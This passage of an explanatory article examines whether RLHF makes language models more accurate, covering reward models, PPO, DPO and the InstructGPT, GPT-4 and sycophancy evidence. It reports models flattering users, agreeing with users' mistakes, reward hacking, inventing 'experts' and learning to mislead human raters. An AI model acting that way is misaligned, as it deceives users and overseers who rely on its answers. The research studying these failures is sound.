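# Effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback on factual accuracy and domain relevance

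## How human feedback is applied after supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it to imitate example answers, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). RLHF usually comes next. People compare answers the model has produced, and developers train a second model to predict those choices by giving each answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

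Researchers developed the method for tasks whose goal is hard to write down as a rule. Early experiments used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and later ones on text summaries. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow general instructions. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Researchers disagree about whether the preferred answer is also the true one and whether it serves a reader with a specialist question.

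### From example answers to a reward model

Suppose a patient types, "I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen for a headache?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it makes bleeding more likely. A good answer advises against the combination unless a doctor has agreed to it, and probably mentions paracetamol as something to ask a pharmacist about. A model that has only been pretrained may not answer at all. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which such a model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy because it is extending the pattern.

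In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a person writes a demonstration, which is the answer the model ought to give. Training then raises the probability of each token of that answer, given the question and the tokens before it. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers and trained on demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

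Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate ideal answers, so somebody has to write each one, and the model never sees a bad answer marked as bad. Pretraining text also contains people's errors along with their knowledge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but not to assert it in half of its answers. People's comparisons of answers can be used to teach the model which responses to prefer, and they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

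The SFT model produces several answers to the warfarin question, and a labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs of answers. These pairs train the reward model, a language model whose final layer outputs a single number for a question and answer together.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each preference as a noisy reading of an underlying strength. Let r_w be the score of the answer that the labeller preferred (the winner) and r_l the score of the other one (the loser). The predicted probability of that choice is

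σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the training loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l).

Suppose the reward model scores an answer that advises the patient against ibuprofen at 1.2, and one that recommends taking it with food at 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a labeller prefers the first answer. If the labeller preferred that answer, the loss is 0.37. If the labeller preferred the second, the loss is 1.17, and the update pushes the score difference more than twice as strongly towards the labeller's choice.

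A preference label records which answer the labeller preferred, but not why. For a medical question, she may have chosen an answer because she knew about a bleeding risk, or because it was shorter, mentioned a pharmacist, or had a tidier layout. The training loss is the same in each case. The reward model learns whatever features of the text predict labellers' choices, so it learns to favour accuracy only to the extent that labellers noticed it and based their choices on it.

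The scores also have no fixed zero point. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question leaves it unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues show for a wider family of preference models. A score can therefore indicate that an answer is better than the alternatives, but not that it is true. If all the answers in a ranking give the same wrong dose, one of them still ranks first, and the reward model learns to score it above the rest.

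Labellers also differ among themselves, and in the InstructGPT project they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labellers outside those groups with 69.6%. Feedback also depends on the instructions labellers receive. When aims conflicted, such as when a user asked for something harmful, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training but asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

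### The objective and its solution

In the last stage the developer trains the language model itself, which researchers in reinforcement learning call the policy. A policy is a probability distribution over answers: π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x)).

E[r(x, y)] is the reward model's average score for the policy's answers to the training prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It measures how far the policy has moved from π_SFT, the SFT model's distribution. The coefficient β controls how strongly this movement is penalized. If the policy gives an answer ten times as often as the SFT model did, the penalty on that answer is β · log 10, or about 2.3β.

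Developers need the KL penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement. It learned from answers typical of the SFT model, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike them. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce text that scores well but that no labeller would choose. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also keeps answers varied, since the policy might otherwise produce only a few high-scoring ones.

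The objective has an exact solution. With both terms under one average, and after division by β, the problem turns into minimising the divergence between π and a re-weighted copy of the SFT model. A divergence never falls below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore the re-weighted copy itself:

π∗(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π∗ is the optimal policy, and exp(r(x, y)/β) grows exponentially with the answer's score. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible answer to x. It only makes the probabilities add up to one, so authors often omit it and write π∗(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

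The value of β strongly affects how often the model gives each answer. If the SFT model is equally likely to give the warning about ibuprofen (score 1.2) and the recommendation (score 0.4), then with β at 1 the optimal policy gives the warning e^0.8 times as often, or about 2.2 to one, which matches the 69% preference among labellers. With β at 0.1, the ratio is e^8, or nearly 3,000 to one. Lowering β thus turns a mild majority among labellers into near-certainty in the model's output, without any new evidence for the claim.

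The formula also implies that RLHF can only shift probability among answers that the SFT model could already produce. A fact to which the SFT model gives almost no probability would need an enormous score to appear in the output. Real training only approximates the formula, so RLHF tends to follow this limit but is not strictly bound by it.

Nobody can compute Z(x) directly, because it sums over every possible text. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, approaches the optimum by trial and error. The current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected result at each point in the answer. The advantage, A, is the actual result minus the expected one. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens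 with a negative advantage less likely. An oversized step on one batch can wreck the model, so *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a cap. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. PPO maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A, where clip keeps ρ within the given range. With ε at 0.2, once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen from 10% to 12%, raising it further on that batch does not increase the objective. The KL penalty separately limits how far the policy moves from the SFT model over the whole of training.

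Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues solve the optimal-policy formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π∗(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, leaving a loss on the policy alone: −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_SFT(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_SFT(y_l|x)]), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger where the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. Unlike PPO, DPO usually learns from a fixed collection of answers rather than from answers the current policy generates. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, the rejected one further,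 which may shift probability to text that nobody compared. He reads the published comparisons as slightly favouring reinforcement learning, but thinks the data matter far more than the algorithm.

### Human, AI and rule-based rewards

Many developers now combine human comparisons with other sources of reward. Lambert describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards alongside SFT and preference training. In this method, a program checks the model's answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

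AI judges now do much of the comparing that people used to do, in large part because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs around a dollar or more, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased toward long answers and text that resembles the judge's own. This difference matters for factual accuracy because noise averages out over many comparisons and systematic error does not. However, the rule may understate human bias, since lay people can share a blind spot about drug interactions just as easily as a model can have one.

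No program can check a free-text reply to the patient on warfarin. For such prompts, developers have turned since about 2025 to rubric rewards, which score an answer against a written list of criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists factual correctness, tone and presentation as typical criteria. A rubric for the warfarin question might give five points for stating the bleeding risk, three for advising the patient to talk to the pharmacist and one for plain language. A friendly answer that omits the risk would then earn at most four of the nine points, whereas a single overall preference could hide the omission.

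*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes preference reward models as broadly applicable but opaque, and verifiable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes that a machine can check. Rubrics can be used for open-ended questions, but according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), they make the reward depend strongly on the quality of the AI judge that applies them. For example, a judge that lacks information about taking ibuprofen with warfarin will misgrade a criterion on that subject, however well the criterion is worded.

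Developers also combine these signals inside one system. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics, which are then used to reward a second model that writes research reports. The rubric model's reward combines a score for ranking the report people preferred above the one they rejected, a one-point penalty for invalid formatting, and an AI judge's rating of rubric quality. Only the ranking score is based directly on human comparisons of reports.

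A finished model is therefore poor evidence about RLHF. Its error rate reflects the combined effects of demonstrations, human and AI preferences, rules and rubrics, and, in some 2026 models, the merging of nine or more specialist models. To isolate the effect of preference training, a study has to compare the same model before and after that stage. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models now switch off the KL penalty entirely, so the optimal-policy formula fits classic RLHF better than it fits some current training.

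### What accuracy and relevance mean

Suppose the patient now asks the same question but pastes in a line from the medicine's leaflet, "Ask your doctor before taking anti-inflammatory painkillers with warfarin", and tells the model to use only the leaflet. The model replies: "Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Taken with warfarin, it makes bleeding more likely, including in the stomach. I am certain of this."

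This answer is factually accurate, meaning that its statements are true. It is not faithful, because a faithful answer contains only what a given source text supports, and the leaflet line mentions neither bleeding nor the stomach. An answer can also be faithful but false, as it would be if it repeated a misprint in the leaflet that allowed the combination.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The answer is right to express certainty because the interaction is well established, but testing calibration properly requires many answers. If a model presented 100 statements as certain and only 80 were true, it would be poorly calibrated even if this answer was good.

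Domain relevance is whether an answer addresses the question with the content, terms and level of detail that its field requires. The patient wanted to know what to do about a headache, but the reply neither advises against ibuprofen nor sends the patient to the doctor, although the leaflet line would have supported the referral. A pharmacist would count the reply as a failure even though every sentence in it is true.

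Some researchers use "hallucination" for any false statement, others for any statement that a source does not support. Ouyang and colleagues counted invented material in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, so their count measured faithfulness. They tested accuracy separately. They did not try to measure honesty, since that would require comparing what a model writes with what it "believes", which nobody can determine by inspecting a large network.

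### How studies measure them

InstructGPT was tested for accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Judges rate each answer separately for truthfulness and informativeness, because an answer like "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative. The questions call for short answers about popular errors, and the test's makers chose many of them because GPT-3, the model InstructGPT was built from, got them wrong. A good result is therefore weak evidence that a model can write an accurate page on drug interactions.

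Claim-by-claim scoring suits longer texts. FActScore, an automatic measure of this kind, splits a text into short single claims, checks each against a reference such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the reference supports, called factual precision. If the reference supports nine of ten claims about warfarin, the score is 90%. The measure does not penalize omissions, so a model that writes only the safest few sentences can score very well. A wrong dose counts the same as a wrong date, and a true claim can be marked as unsupported if the reference does not contain it.

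Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, human or AI, prefers one model's answer to another's. Ouyang and colleagues used it as their main measure, comparing each model with their largest SFT model. Win rate captures much of what users care about, but like the training labels, it records which answer was preferred and not why. A higher win rate after RLHF therefore shows that the training did what its designers intended, but doesn't show whether the model's answers became more accurate.

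In expert rating, people from the field, such as physicians or pharmacists, grade answers for correctness, completeness or likely harm. This is the most direct test of domain relevance, but it is slow and expensive, so samples tend to be small. Experts also disagree with one another and can miss errors in fluent answers. Ouyang and colleagues collected similar quality ratings on a seven-point scale, but from contractors with general backgrounds, whose screening test covered harmful content and sensitivity to different groups' preferences.

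Researchers disagree about how RLHF affects accuracy. Some cite InstructGPT's gains in truthfulness and argue that RLHF makes models more accurate because labellers mark down the falsehoods they recognise. Others argue that it rewards what sounds right, because labellers cannot check most claims and respond to confidence, length and polish instead. A third view is that the effect depends on the reward chosen, so a reward built to measure truth can improve accuracy while one built on general approval may not.

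## The case that human feedback makes models more accurate

In an April 2023 talk at UC Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*, John Schulman argued that supervised fine-tuning alone cannot stop a model from making things up. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led a team working on ChatGPT and RLHF, thought RLHF can make a model more truthful and better at expressing uncertainty. His reasoning explains why models invent facts and offers a remedy, so it predicts more than the general hope that labellers will mark down falsehoods.

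### How imitation can teach a model to invent

Suppose a pharmacist writes an SFT demonstration that answers a question about a rarely used drug. Her answer gives the exact daily dose above which the drug becomes risky to take with warfarin. If the model learned that figure in pretraining, the demonstration teaches it to state the figure when somebody asks, which is what the developer wants.

If the model never learned the figure, training still makes the figure more probable, because the SFT loss depends only on how closely the model reproduces the pharmacist's text. The model may memorise this one dose, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Developers want fine-tuning to carry over to new questions, but the model may also learn from this example to answer questions about drugs with exact doses, and then invent doses for drugs it has no information about.

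The opposite mistake is also possible. If the pharmacist writes "I am not sure" about a dose that the model could have stated correctly, the demonstration trains the model not to give it. A developer could avoid both errors by matching every demonstration to the facts the model can already state correctly, but nobody has a list of those facts for a large model.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, and the reward depends on the quality of that answer, regardless of what a pharmacist would have written. Say the model makes up doses for 100 unfamiliar drugs and five happen to be right. A scorer who can check doses will reward five answers and mark down 95, so invented doses score badly on average. Answers based on well-learned facts score well most of the time. Training should therefore push the model towards giving a dose when it has good grounds for one and hedging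 when it doesn't, without the developer having to find out which doses the model has learned.

Yoav Goldberg (2023), a researcher in language processing, made the argument at greater length the same month. He had doubted that reinforcement learning was worthwhile, because imitation works well in practice and reinforcement learning gives the model only one score at the end of a long answer, without showing which part earned it. He was not persuaded by the common defence that imitation penalises a model for harmless differences in wording. He gave more weight to a point from learning theory. A learner who only sees examples depends on the teacher to include the important ones, whereas a learner who can propose an answer and be told it is wrong will find the mistake even if the teacher is careless.

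Goldberg thought Schulman's argument stronger than either of these, but applied it only to requests for a fact where the user supplies no text. The model then has to rely on its own knowledge, and imitation can teach it to bluff. Goldberg considered supervised training very effective when the user supplies a document to summarise or search, because the answer is in that document. Creative writing raises no question of truth.

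Goldberg also saw a problem with the open models of early 2023, many of which developers had trained to copy ChatGPT's answers. Because such a model contains different information from ChatGPT, it should learn to make up answers when it lacks facts that ChatGPT had. It may also learn to decline questions that it could answer but ChatGPT could not.

Later work supports the first half of the argument. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues) reports that SFT on new facts can increase hallucinations about things the model learned in pretraining. The second half, that scoring the model's own answers cures the problem, depends on more than this finding.

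### What the argument assumes

This argument assumes that a model carries usable information about what it knows. If it assigns the same probability to a well-learned dose and to a guess, no reward can teach it to treat them differently. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) offers some support for the assumption. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence differed from its actual rate of correct answers by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. After the later training stages, which included RLHF, the average gap was 7.4 points. So the information was present before RLHF, but the model's probabilities were a less reliable guide to it afterwards. The trained model might still express doubt in words, which this test did not measure. Choosing among four given answers is also easier than judging a dose the model has just written.

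The argument also holds only if the reward penalises errors. The scorer in the dose example could check every figure, but a reward model learns to penalise invented claims only if labellers notice and consistently reject them.

This assumption was doubtful on specialist questions for InstructGPT, OpenAI's best-documented use of the method. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, so the reward model probably saw few comparisons made by people who could assess a drug dose. Usually only one contractor labelled each comparison, and the training instructions put helpfulness first. A few months after the Berkeley talk, Schulman described the weakness in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023), which treats RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what the developer wants and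 what training achieves.

This objection applies less to Goldberg's version of the argument, because he counts any training against an external score as reinforcement learning. To make the method affordable, he proposed having a second model, rather than a person, compare each answer with a human-written reference. His argument therefore supports training on a score that tracks correctness, and it supports training on human preferences only to the extent that they track correctness too.

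Goldberg also argued that RLHF can't reward a model for writing "I don't know" if the model never writes it, since RLHF mostly works with answers that the SFT model already produces. He suggested teaching the phrase through SFT first and then using reinforcement learning to refine when the model uses it. He considered it an open question how to keep the model from overusing the phrase, since that depends on how the reward for abstaining compares with the rewards for right and wrong answers.

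### InstructGPT and invented content

InstructGPT was the first large test of RLHF on general instructions. After labellers supplied demonstrations and rankings, Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. They trained models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The version they named InstructGPT also trained on some pretraining text during PPO, to limit drops in performance on other benchmarks.

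Labellers checked outputs for made-up information on closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, where the answer should use only the supplied text. They found some in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. Both figures measure faithfulness to the supplied text.

The main objection is that GPT-3 is the wrong comparison. It had only been pretrained, so InstructGPT's lead over it reflects both the demonstrations and RLHF. The SFT model's hallucination rate appears only in a bar chart in the paper, which some readers take to show that the model hallucinated more after RLHF than after SFT alone.

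*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 post announcing the models, reports hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT model and 17.2% for InstructGPT, the RLHF model. The InstructGPT paper gives 21% for the RLHF model. On either figure, training on demonstrations accounts for all of the improvement over GPT-3, and the RLHF model hallucinates more than twice as often as the SFT model.

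That result is a serious problem for anyone who cites the fall from 41% to 21% as evidence for RLHF, but it is weaker evidence that the reinforcement learning itself caused the rise. The rates pool all three model sizes, so they don't show whether the largest model got worse or by how much. Ouyang and colleagues also used different SFT models for the comparison and for the start of PPO. They trained the comparison model for 16 passes over the demonstrations and selected it by its reward-model score, but they started PPO from a model trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Nobody has published the hallucination rate of that starting model.

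Length may also affect the results, because labellers gave each output a single yes or no for invented content, and a longer summary has more chances to fail. On a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their SFT model was writing very short or degenerate responses. If it did the same when summarising, its low rate of invented content would be partly due to how little it wrote.

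Goldberg expected imitation to work well on closed-domain tasks because the model needs only the information in the prompt. The low hallucination rate after SFT is consistent with this. The rise after RLHF counts against the broad claim that human feedback reduces hallucination, but it doesn't test Schulman's argument, which concerns questions that the model must answer from memory.

### InstructGPT on TruthfulQA

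TruthfulQA comes closer, because its 817 questions come without a source text. A typical question is whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often as GPT-3", which they changed to "more often than GPT-3" in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. In their results section, they call the improvements "small but significant" and report that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT does slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size.

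The table in OpenAI's post supports the stronger wording. It lists scores of 22.4% for GPT-3, 20.6% for the SFT model and 41.3% for InstructGPT. On this measure, training on demonstrations did not improve accuracy, and the score doubled only after RLHF.

An appendix to the paper gives the results by model size. For these results, a trained model judged the answers instead of people, and each prompt began with six example questions and answers. The figures are the share of answers judged both true and informative.

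| Model | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.3% | 18.6% | 25.1% |
| SFT | 26.7% | 25.3% | 27.1% |
| PPO without pretraining text | 52.4% | 57.4% | 75.2% |
| InstructGPT (PPO with pretraining text) | 28.5% | 46.4% | 68.9% |

InstructGPT beats the SFT model by about 42 percentage points at 175 billion parameters. At 1.3 billion, the gap is less than two points, although PPO without the pretraining text nearly doubles the SFT score even at that size. The gain is therefore "small" only for the smallest InstructGPT model, at least as scored by this automatic judge. The caution about different SFT models also applies to these figures, but only a very unusual starting model would explain a 42-point gap.

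InstructGPT improved by making fewer false statements and by giving fewer true but uninformative answers. The largest SFT model gave a true answer 51.5% of the time, but only 27.1% of its answers were both true and informative, so about a quarter were true but uninformative. For InstructGPT, the two figures were 71.2% and 68.9%, so only about 2% of its answers were true but uninformative. This is what we would expect from Schulman's argument for facts a model knows.

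The evidence for the prediction about hedging is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. They report that their PPO models then leaned towards true but uninformative answers, and that GPT-3 was worse at this. The automatic scores for the largest PPO model without pretraining text match that description. With the added instruction, its share of true answers rose from 75.5% to 94.4%, while its share of true and informative ones fell from 75.2% to 58.8%. But the largest InstructGPT model's share of true answers fell from 71.2% to 61.0%, so by this measure it made more false statements when told to be careful. Since two versions trained on the same human feedback responded to the instruction in opposite ways, it is hard to argue that the feedback taught them a general ability to recognise uncertainty.

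InstructGPT also hedged when there was little uncertainty. When asked what happens if somebody fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately and listed possible factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility, and the reward model learned to favour hedging itself. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model attributed several theories to "some experts", whom it had invented, then added that no hard evidence supported them. These examples are hand-picked and don't show how often such answers occur, but they illustrate how a labeller's preference for cautious language can teach a model to use it without learning when caution is warranted.

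TruthfulQA's focus on popular misconceptions also limits it as a test of Schulman's argument. For many of the questions, a labeller with a general education knows the right answer or can find it quickly, and the pretraining text usually contains both the myth and the correction. A large gain is therefore good evidence that RLHF can bring out knowledge the model shares with labellers, but poor evidence of how RLHF affects answers about facts, such as a drug dose, that the model hasn't learned and the labeller doesn't know.

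### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI described a similar pattern when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the pretrained model was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, but after RLHF it was much better. On the multiple-choice sections of academic and professional exams, the pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

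The later training changed how the model answered questions on which common belief and fact diverge, but its exam performance barely changed. Together, these results suggest that the training added little knowledge. This agrees with the optimal-policy formula, in which the reward only re-weights answers the model could already give.

GPT-4's results isolate the effect of RLHF less well than InstructGPT's, because OpenAI compared the pretrained model with the finished one and published no scores for the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA may therefore come from the demonstrations used in SFT. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model on internal tests of factual accuracy, but the two models also differ in pretraining, so that gap cannot be attributed to human feedback.

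## The case that human feedback rewards what sounds right

Most labellers would have to look up whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, but a labeller comparing two answers to that question still has to pick one. If she can't tell which is true, she will go by what she can see, such as how long and fluent each answer is, how confident it sounds, and whether it agrees with the person asking.

Critics of RLHF argue that the reward model learns to score features that make an answer sound right, rather than its truth, and that the policy then learns to produce more of those features. For this to happen, raters must favour the features even when they conflict with accuracy, and optimisation must amplify that preference.

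### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply this to language models in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They distinguish what developers want, r*, from the reward used in training, r̃. Early in training, answers with a high r̃ also tend to have a high r*. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unfamiliar text, where surface features such as an authoritative tone can dominate r̃. Reward hacking occurs when training makes the model more likely to give answers that raise r̃ but lower r*.

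The optimal-policy formula shows that a biased reward can do harm even on ordinary text. In the warfarin example, suppose the SFT model gives one of two answers. With probability 0.6, it correctly advises against ibuprofen in one plain sentence. With probability 0.4, it writes several warm, confident paragraphs falsely claiming that ibuprofen is safe with food. The reward model scores the plain answer at 0.5 and the fluent one at 1.0, so under the Bradley–Terry model about 62% of labellers would prefer the false answer.

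With β at 1, the false answer's share under the optimal policy is

0.4·e^1.0 / (0.6·e^0.5 + 0.4·e^1.0) = 1.087 / (0.989 + 1.087) ≈ 52%.

With β at 0.25, the exponents become 2 and 4, and the share of false answers is 21.84 / (4.43 + 21.84), or about 83%. The average reward rises from 0.70 under the SFT model to 0.92. A developer who watched only the reward would see a clear improvement, even though the share of true answers fell from 60% to 17%.

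This example leaves out answers that are both true and fluent. Suppose the reward model gives 0.5 points for truth and 1.0 for fluency, so the plain true answer still scores 0.5 and the false answer 1.0. A fluent true answer scores 1.5. If the SFT model gives the plain true answer 50% of the time, the fluent true answer 10%, and the false answer 40%, then training with β at 0.25 raises the fluent true answer's share to 61% and lowers the false answer's to 33%. A biased reward can therefore still improve accuracy if it gives truth some weight and the model can state the truth fluently. That is plausible for a well-known drug interaction, but much less plausible for a dose the model never learned, because the model then has no reliable true answer to state fluently.

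### What raters overlook

Raters give some weight to truth but more to other qualities. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers score 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, far more than factual errors or departures from the supplied text did.

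Raters also had trouble separating one fault from another. Some texts answered a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less factual, but raters still marked them down on factual accuracy. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form a general impression, which then influences how they judge each kind of error.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the errors as before, and Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 of the answers. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

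| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers were the most accurate of the three by the crowdworkers' count but the least accurate by the researchers' own. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' judgments would learn to rank the answers in the wrong order.

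The researchers' count has weaknesses. They knew what they were testing, and their 300 answers covered five styles (the other two used simple or complex language), with about 60 answers each. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could therefore amount to two or three answers, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to explain that way.

Assertiveness also correlated strongly (0.68) with overall quality scores, although good answers may simply sound more confident. Raters preferred longer answers too, until the text began to repeat itself. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers reported, and the researchers found fewer errors in complex answers than in simple ones.

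Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality score. The two models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF.

### Agreement with the user

A false answer can also appeal to people because it confirms what they already think. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it favours answers that users will approve of over true ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) reports this behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

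Those results describe finished models, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the preference data. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each differed on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

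They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. For each one, the model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake and two kinds of true answer. The false answer scored higher than a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time, probably largely because the correction was short and gave no reasons. A true answer that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false one, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

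Five crowdworkers also compared each false answer with the true answer that gave an explanation. They tended to choose the true one, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. To make the test hard, the researchers instructed a model to write deceptive answers, used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts, and told the crowdworkers not to look anything up. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so their choices measure how persuasive a false argument is more than how much people like being agreed with.

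Evidence on whether optimising against a reward model increases sycophancy is mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers followed users' suggestions less and repeated their mistakes less. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more and gave more flattering feedback on their arguments. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and often unclear about whether the reward, the algorithm or their interaction is responsible.

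In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) question whether people generally prefer answers that agree with them. They used an AI grader to score how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and to judge whether the claim was valid, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault.

In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured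 the less agreeable one.

These results weaken the claim that human feedback generally rewards flattery, but a small average preference can still matter after optimisation. Excluding ties, the 10.6-point gap means the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.35 in the Bradley–Terry model. If nothing else separated two answers, training with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable one by about 35. The reward model may also fail to learn when it is appropriate to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims can teach a model to associate agreement with reward broadly.

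### A test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the critics' argument directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with RLHF on two tasks and had people judge the answers before and after. They compared each model with the SFT model from which its reinforcement learning started, which avoids the problem with InstructGPT's published hallucination rates.

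The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems, and a model called DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python solutions to them. Both datasets include a way to check whether an answer is correct, so the researchers could compare people's verdicts with the truth.

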